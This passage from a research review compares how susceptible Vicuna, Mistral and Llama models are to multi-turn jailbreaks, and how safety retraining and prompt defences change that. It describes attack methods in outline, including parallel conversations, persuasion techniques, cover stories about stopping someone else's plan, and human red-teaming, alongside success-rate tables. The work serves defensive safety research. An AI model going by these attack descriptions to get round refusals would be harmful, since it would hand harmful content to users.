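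*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) tested ten models on 100 requests using TEMPEST, an attack that runs several conversations per request in parallel and drops the less promising ones. Each request was allowed up to six conversations of five turns each. Mistral Large 3, a newer model, gave harmful answers to all 100 requests after only 115 messages in total. Almost every request succeeded on the first message, so the 100% success rate doesn't show whether the conversation matters.

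Young reports that the average number of turns to a jailbreak ranges from 1.0 for Mistral Large 3 to 22.7 for MiniMax M2. The higher figure matches the number of stored attack messages divided by all 100 requests, including those on which the attack failed, so it measures attack messages per request. It can't be the length of a conversation, since no conversation could exceed five turns.

MiniMax M2 gave harmful answers to 55 requests, and the attack sent it 4,260 messages. These totals could come from a model that complied at random with 1.3% of messages or from one that complied only after careful preparation. DeepSeek V3.1 both wrote and judged the attacks, which adds some doubt about the exact rates. Young did not test any Vicuna or Llama models, and Mistral Large 3 is far larger and newer than Mistral-7B.

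Not all of the older models fail without an attack. Mistral-7B-v0.1 answered most of Zheng and colleagues' harmful questions without one, so a multi-turn attack on it can reveal little more. But Vicuna refused nearly all of Yang and colleagues' direct requests, so it takes an attack to expose its weakness, even if a single-turn attack is enough.

*PsychJail* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for each turn for Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B. For each target, it trained a small attacker model to choose among 40 persuasion techniques, such as telling a story or appealing to logic, and tested the attacker on 543 requests, with up to five messages per conversation. The table compares the share of requests that had succeeded after each message with the ceiling for repetition, based on the success rate of the first message.

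| Model | After 1 message | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, measured | 63.2% | 91.0% | 93.6% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, ceiling | 63.2% | 86.4% | 95.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, measured | 67.2% | 78.3% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ceiling | 67.2% | 89.3% | 96.5% |

The first message worked slightly less often on Mistral than on Llama-3.1, though the difference could be chance (z of about 1.4). Mistral was more vulnerable only from the second message on. When the first message failed, the second succeeded on 76% of requests with Mistral and 34% with Llama-3.1.

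This is the opposite of what we would expect if the weaker model failed before the conversation began. The requests left after the first message should also be harder than average, yet the second message succeeded more often on Mistral than the first had (z of about 3.3), which repetition alone can't explain. The results for Llama-3.1 stay well below the ceiling, as they would if the attacker were repeatedly trying requests of very uneven difficulty.

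The way Feng and colleagues trained the attackers makes it hard to identify why a second message increases success. A success on the second message earned half as much reward as one on the first, so the attackers learned to open with a strong attack. Success on 63% of first messages therefore does not mean that Mistral answers 63% of plain requests. The attacker also read the first reply before writing the second message, so the gain could come from what it learned from that reply as well as from the conversation's effect on the target model. The attacker trained on Mistral may also have learned to use some of its first messages to prepare for the second.

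Persuasion techniques that rely on commitment or a relationship, such as starting with a small favour, seem the most likely to benefit from a conversation. They accounted for 7.8% of the successes on Mistral and at most 2.5% on each of the other three targets. This is a real difference, but these techniques explain only a small part of Mistral's vulnerability.

Feng and colleagues' comparison with older attacks further supports the view that multi-turn tests repeat single-turn results. On HarmBench, three of the four single-turn methods succeeded more often on Mistral than on Llama-3.1, by about 25 to 33 percentage points. Six of the seven multi-turn methods, including Feng and colleagues' own, also succeeded more often on Mistral, by 5 to 21 points. Single-turn tests alone would usually have ranked the two models in the same order, with a larger gap. Conversations may therefore strongly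 affect whether an attack succeeds without changing which of two models is easier to attack.

### An experiment with and without the history

To settle the question for the four families, researchers would have to vary only the target's memory of the conversation. A brief search found no study that does this on all four. Wei and colleagues come closest, but their method starts from attacks that have already run.

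The experiment could use Vicuna-7B-v1.5, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the same attacker model and the same requests. Each attack would run in three versions:

1. The target sees the whole conversation, as in an ordinary multi-turn attack.
2. The target sees only the latest message. The attacker model still sees every reply, so it can learn from refusals just as well.
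3. Every message asks for the harmful answer in new words, and the target again sees only that message.

In the second version, the attacker would have to make each message understandable without the earlier ones. For example, "How does she do it?" in the card-trick conversation would have to name the performer and the trick. Repetition is most likely to succeed in the third version, because no messages are used for opening questions.

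All versions need the same limit on messages to the target. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), for example, gives multi-turn attacks one conversation of up to five turns and PAIR up to five queries. The limit should also cover retries and restarts, which changed the results considerably in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. Researchers should sample the target's responses with some randomness, since an identical message would otherwise always get the same answer. They should report the success rate after each message, because the final rates may all be near 100%.

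For each model, the effect of the conversation is then

effect = ASR with history − ASR without history

A positive effect would show that context matters for that model, but it would help explain the differences between families only if it also differed from one model to another. With success rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two models' effects is about 1/√n for n requests, so detecting a difference of ten points takes roughly 400 requests. Most of the tests on these models used between 50 and 300 requests.

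Attacks succeed more often on Vicuna than on Llama-2. If that gap were the same with and without conversation history, multi-turn tests would be measuring a general weakness in Vicuna's refusals. If the gap were much larger with history, Llama-2's training must have given it some protection specific to conversations. If the gap were smaller with history, as Cheng and colleagues' comparison with PAIR suggests, Llama-2 would have the more distinct multi-turn weakness, even though it is harder to attack overall.

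## What happens when the same model is retrained or given a defence

Vicuna, Mistral, Llama-2 and Llama-3 differ in pretraining, safety training, ability and default prompts, so comparing them can't isolate a cause. The four views also disagree about which of these factors changes a model's susceptibility when researchers change it alone, which is easier to test. Researchers can attack a checkpoint, train it further on multi-turn safety examples, and then repeat the attack. The architecture, pretraining and test settings stay the same, so a large change in susceptibility must come from the extra training.

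### Training on attacks that worked

Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced ActorAttack in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* and also used it to produce safety data. They ran it on a DeepSeek model with 600 harmful requests and collected 1,000 successful conversations. A judge model then found the first harmful answer in each, and the DeepSeek model wrote a refusal to replace it. Because ActorAttack often gets harmful material before its last question, many of these examples contain a refusal partway through the conversation.

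Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on the examples, mixed with twice as many ordinary conversations. The training used LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

| Measure | Original model | With 500 safety examples | With 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, ActorAttack | 78% | 34% | 32% |
| ASR, Crescendo | 24% | 14% | 12% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.94 | 75.51 | 73.31 |
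| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.54 | 55.49 | 52.44 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.51 | 66.75 | 66.94 |
| Conversation (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 6.61 | 6.1 | 6.0 |

The first 500 examples gave nearly all the protection. The next 500 lowered the attack success rates by only two points each, while the mathematics and programming scores fell by another two to three points. The comparison doesn't include a measure of over-refusal or a model trained on the ordinary conversations alone. Without that model, it is unclear how much of the lost ability comes from the safety examples.

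Crescendo's success rate fell from 24% to 12% even though the training data contained no Crescendo attacks, which suggests that the protection carries over to other attacks. But every success rate in the table is an even whole number, which suggests that there were 50 test requests. If so, the fall is only six requests and could be due to chance (z of about 1.6). The 24% starting rate is also surprisingly low, since a revised version of the paper reports a 60% success rate for Crescendo on the same model in its main comparison.

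### Preference training against one kind of story

In *Red Queen*, Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) trained Llama models to resist a narrower attack, in which the user claims to be trying to stop someone else's harmful plan and asks the model what such a plan might look like. The attack uses fixed scripts, which combine 40 scenarios with 1,400 harmful actions to make 56,000 conversations.

The Red Queen Guard defence consists of 11,200 successful attack conversations with safe answers written by Llama-3.1-405B. Direct preference optimisation on this data trains each model to prefer the safe answers.

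| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | Following instructions (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 1.2% | 48.3, then 48.3 | 27.8, then 26.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37.9% | 1.3% | 55.1, then 55.1 | 34.9, then 36.8 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 50.2% | 0.1% | 64.5, then 64.2 | 32.0, then 32.1 |

(The 8B starting rate may belong to a different checkpoint, because elsewhere in the paper the same figure appears under Llama-3-8B.)

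The training almost eliminated this attack and reduced the models' ability only slightly. The test used 5,539 conversations that were not in the training data, but the training data included all 40 scenarios. The models may therefore have learned to recognise these particular stories instead of concealed harmful aims in general, and the main results include no other attack. The two ability tests also don't measure over-refusal, and the models might now refuse someone who really wants advice on preventing a crime.

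Jiang and colleagues also added 11,500 examples from HH-RLHF, a widely used human preference dataset, to the 70B model's training data. The attack's success rate then fell only to 26.0%, compared with 1.3% when they used Red Queen Guard alone. They suggest that HH-RLHF's annotators followed their own intuitions rather than a consistent safety goal, so the two datasets trained the model toward conflicting behaviour.

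### The same training on a Mistral model and on Llama-2

In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the same training to Llama-2-7b-chat and Zephyr-7B-beta, a retrained version of Mistral 7B, which makes their study the most useful comparison for the four families. They trained each target and an attacker model against each other for three rounds, with conversations of up to five turns. Each round used 600 harmful aims, plus 1,000 harmless prompts to keep the target useful.

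Much multi-turn training judges only the last answer. Guo and colleagues also wanted to correct earlier answers that look acceptable but lead to a harmful one. At a risky turn, they took two possible answers, r and r′, and continued the conversation from each. A reward model then scored the two endings for harmfulness and helpfulness, giving R and R′. For one such pair, the training minimises

loss = ( (1/η) × [ log( π_new(r) / π_old(r) ) − log( π_new(r′) / π_old(r′) ) ] − (R − R′) )²

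Here π_old and π_new are the model's probabilities of giving an answer before and after the update, given the conversation so far, and η controls how strongly the rewards change the model. If r leads to a better ending than r′, the loss is smallest when the update raises the probability of r relative to r′ by an amount that matches the difference in reward. An early answer can therefore become less likely because of what happens several turns later.

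The attack rates in this table are for the final version of the attacker model. *MTSA* tested attacks on 200 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Stage | Zephyr-7B-beta | Llama-2-7b-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.5% | 50.5% |
| After round 1 | 42.5% | 32.0% |
| After round 2 | 30.5% | 27.5% |
| After round 3 | 23.5% | 24.0% |

The same further training reduced the gap between the Mistral model and Llama-2 under this attack from 24 points (z of about 5) to half a point, or one request. Guo and colleagues also attacked Vicuna-7B, which started at 64.0%, but they didn't retrain it, so it is unknown whether it would have ended up at the same level.

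The result depends partly on the attacker, because both models had trained against earlier versions of it. Only Zephyr has results for attacks that were not used in training. ActorAttack's success rate against it fell from 43.5% to 12.5%, and the Red Queen attack's fell from 57.5% to 19.5%. Both drops are too large to be due to chance if the test again used 200 requests.

Both models lost little ability. Their MT-Bench scores barely changed, and their AlpacaEval scores each fell by about one point. Two rival methods, HARM and MART, lowered the attack's success rate less and reduced ability more.

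The paper is inconsistent about over-refusal. According to its text, the rate of false refusals rose by 5.62%, but in its results table the XSTest score, where lower is better, fell from 0.283 to 0.231 on Zephyr and from 0.340 to 0.252 on Llama-2. It is therefore unclear whether the models gained their resistance by refusing more harmless requests.

### One model and three sets of training data

*X-Teaming* (2025) compares three versions of Llama-3.1-8B that were trained with the same settings but on different data. One was trained only on general data. The other two also had multi-turn safety data, either Ren and colleagues' set or 14,000 conversations from a new collection called XGuard-Train. The X-Teaming attack succeeded 80.5% of the time against the version trained only on general data, 49.1% against the one with Ren and colleagues' data and 22.6% against the one with XGuard-Train.

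The general-data version provides the control missing from Ren and colleagues' experiment. Their data lowered the success rate by 31 points against an attack that was not used to build it. This is stronger evidence than the Crescendo result that some of the protection extends to other attacks. XGuard-Train lowered the success rate by 58 points, but its data came from the X-Teaming project, which gave it an advantage in this test.

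The ranking of the two training sets reverses under a second multi-turn attack. Across both attacks, the average success rate was 20.8% after training on XGuard-Train and 29.0% after training on Ren and colleagues' data. If these are plain means, the second attack succeeded about 19% of the time with XGuard-Train and 9% with Ren and colleagues' data. A model's apparent susceptibility therefore depends on how closely the test resembles its training.

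Newer methods differ mainly in which turns they correct. *MUSE* (2025) explores many possible continuations of a conversation and trains on both the harmful endings and the risky turns before them. MAGIC (2026) trains an attacker and a defender together, as Guo and colleagues did. The training sets can be small. *Into the Gray Zone* (2026) retrained Llama-3-8B on only about 900 safe conversations. But *Not All Turns Matter* argues that existing defences still can't identify precisely which turn creates the danger. They may miss a risk that builds early, or respond so broadly that the model becomes less helpful.

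### Human testers against defended versions of Llama-3

The attacks in these experiments were automated. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced human testers for *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. The testers attacked four defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with a defence designed to work against attacks in general:

- **Circuit breakers**, which Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested, disrupt activations linked to harmful content.
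- **CYGNET** is a closed commercial model that also works by changing activations.
- **Latent adversarial training** disturbs the model's activations during training in ways that encourage harmful answers, and trains it to behave safely anyway.
- **DERTA** trains the model to switch to a refusal at any point in an answer, including after a harmful beginning.

The test used 240 HarmBench requests. Up to three testers could try each request independently, and each had up to 30 minutes. Reviewers checked the successes, and GPT-4o made the final decision. The human attacks succeeded on more than 70% of requests against defences for which automated single-turn attacks had reported single-digit success rates.

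Human testers succeeded on 70.4% of requests against CYGNET, whereas several automated attacks had scored 0% in the defence's original paper. Li and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly because the set-ups differed. For the other three defences, they ran six automated attacks themselves and counted a success if any of them worked. Human testers still did better by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points.

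The human testers used more than one turn in 91.62% of their successful conversations, but they could use as many turns as they liked, so a single message might also have worked for some of these requests. People also differ from the automated attacks in skill and in the time they spend. The experiment therefore shows that the defences fail against skilled people in conversation, but not how much of the failure is due to using multiple turns.

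The ranking of the defences also changed. CYGNET resisted automated attacks better than circuit breakers did, but the testers succeeded more often against CYGNET. A defence's score against one kind of attacker therefore doesn't reliably predict its score against another.

Li and colleagues' human testers attacked only defended models, so we can't tell from their success rates whether the defences made Llama-3 harder for people to jailbreak. Bullwinkel and colleagues later ran an automated test that included the original model, and found that circuit breakers lowered Crescendo's success rate by only ten points. The gains in the other experiments came from training on whole conversations, but no human testers like Li and colleagues' attacked those models.

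### Whether Vicuna or Llama-2 gains more from a defence

Other defences alter or filter the messages and leave the weights unchanged. Cheng and colleagues tested five of these against their multi-turn attack. Two filters, which block text that a language model scores as unlikely, had no effect because the attack uses ordinary English. The other three lowered the attack's success rate by different amounts.

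| Defence | Vicuna | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 52% |
| GPT-4 rewrites the messages | 88% | 50% |
| SmoothLLM, which combines answers to randomly altered copies | 70% | 42% |
| Self-reminder | 66% | 26% |

Cheng and colleagues attribute most of SmoothLLM's effect to garbled messages, which led the models to ask for clarification. The self-reminder, an added safety instruction, worked best on both models.

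The success rate fell by 24 points on Vicuna and 26 on Llama-2, so the two models gained about equally in points. Relative to the starting rates, Llama-2 gained more: the reminder stopped half of the attacks that had worked on it, compared with 27% on Vicuna. A third measure uses the odds of success, which compare successes with failures:

odds = p / (1 − p)

Measured by odds, Vicuna improved more than Llama-2. The odds fell from 9 (0.90/0.10) to 1.94 (0.66/0.34) for Vicuna, a factor of 4.6, and from 1.08 to 0.35 for Llama-2, a factor of 3.1.

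The measures disagree because the two models started from different rates. The reminder raised the number of attacks Vicuna resisted from five of 50 to 17, more than three times as many. Llama-2 went from 24 to 37, about one and a half times as many. The relative fall in successful attacks leaves out this rise in failed attacks, whereas the change in odds includes both. For Vicuna, the odds of success fell by a factor of 4.6, which is the reduction in successes (90%/66%) multiplied by the increase in failures (34%/10%).

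The right scale depends on the purpose. Percentage points are useful to a provider that expects a fixed number of attacks, because they show how many harmful answers a defence prevents per hundred attacks. The relative fall shows what share of harmful answers the defence eliminates. Odds are useful if each model has some underlying resistance that a defence adds to, because the same addition changes the success rate less when that rate is close to 0% or 100%.

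With only 50 requests, the difference between the two models' gains could be due to chance on all three measures. The choice of measure also doesn't always matter, since SmoothLLM helped Vicuna more on all three, and Guo and colleagues' training likewise helped Zephyr more than Llama-2. A claim that one family benefits more from a defence is most convincing when it holds on every measure.

### How the results bear on the four views

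These results best support the view that safety training explains why the models differ in susceptibility. A modest amount of further training lowered multi-turn success rates by tens of percentage points without changing the model's architecture or pretraining, and the same training brought a Mistral model level with Llama-2. The results also suggest that the content of the training matters more than its amount. Adding general preference data weakened Red Queen Guard, and a few hundred well-chosen conversations gave Llama-3 most of the protection available from Ren and colleagues' data.

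Training on multi-turn safety examples makes Mistral and Llama models harder to jailbreak, but this doesn't prove that Mistral was originally more susceptible than Llama-2 because it lacked such examples. The difference could have another cause that the new training compensates for.

The retraining results give less support to the view that models are easier to lead when they follow conversations better. Before the models were trained to resist it, the Red Queen attack succeeded more often on larger Llama-3.1 models, which fits that view. After training, it succeeded least often on the largest of the three, the 405B model, which lost almost none of its ability. Greater ability therefore doesn't have to make a model more vulnerable, and it may help the model apply what it has learned about an attack. The view could still explain why larger models are easier to lead when their safety training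 has neglected multi-turn conversations.

Guo and colleagues' XSTest scores conflict with their paper's text on over-refusal, so it remains unclear whether broad refusal is necessary for resistance. If the scores are correct, both models became more resistant while refusing fewer harmless questions, which would show that it isn't necessary. Some of the protection may instead have come from extra caution if the text is correct.

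Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training most directly test the view that susceptibility depends on how a model computes refusal, because both intervene in the activations. Both are weak against human attackers, which fits the idea that a conversation moves harmful content away from the activations covered in training. But all the defences started from the same Llama-3 checkpoint, so they can't show whether the original model families differ in this way. Measuring the refusal signal in Zephyr and Llama-2 before and after Guo and colleagues' training would be more informative.

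There is mixed support for the view that test settings produce much of the difference. Settings can't explain a large fall in attack success when the same attack and judge are used before and after training. But the self-reminder halved the attack success rate against Llama-2 without changing its weights, so a difference in prompts alone can matter as much as some retraining. The choice of attack also determined which training data looked best in *X-Teaming* and which defence looked best in Li and colleagues' test.

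### One base model and several kinds of safety training

*X-Teaming* comes close to the experiment that would settle the most, but its versions don't correspond to the way the four families were made. A better starting point would be the Llama 2 base model, because both Vicuna v1.5 and Llama-2-chat came from it. Researchers could give separate copies the same general conversations and vary only the safety examples:

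1. No added safety examples.
2. Refusals copied from another chatbot, as in Vicuna's training.
3. Refusals of direct harmful requests.
4. The same number of refusals, but placed partway through escalating conversations.
5. The examples from version 4, with some replaced by helpful answers to harmless questions that look suspicious.

Versions 2 to 5 should have the same number of safety examples, so that the amount of training doesn't vary along with its content. Researchers should train each version several times with different random seeds, because two copies trained the same way may still differ.

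The researchers would then test every version on the same recorded attack conversations, which must include types of attack not used to create the training data. A second test should use adaptive attacks, with the same number of attempts against each version, ideally followed by tests with human attackers. If success rates are near 50%, showing a ten-point difference between two versions takes about 200 requests for each. The researchers should also measure each version's general ability and how often it refuses harmless requests.

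If version 2 were as susceptible as Vicuna and version 4 as resistant as Llama-2-chat, safety training would be enough to reproduce the gap between those two models. If all five versions were about equally susceptible, that would be strong evidence against the view that safety training explains the differences. Comparing versions 4 and 5 would show whether teaching a model to answer suspicious-looking questions makes it easier to jailbreak over several turns, as some suspect happened with Llama-3.

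Repeating the experiment with the Mistral 7B and Llama 3 base models would test the role of pretraining and ability. If the same safety examples left both models and Llama 2 equally susceptible, the base model would matter little. If the retrained Llama 3 were consistently more susceptible than the retrained Llama 2, differences in safety training could not be the reason, and the result would be the best evidence so far for the explanation based on how well a model follows a conversation.
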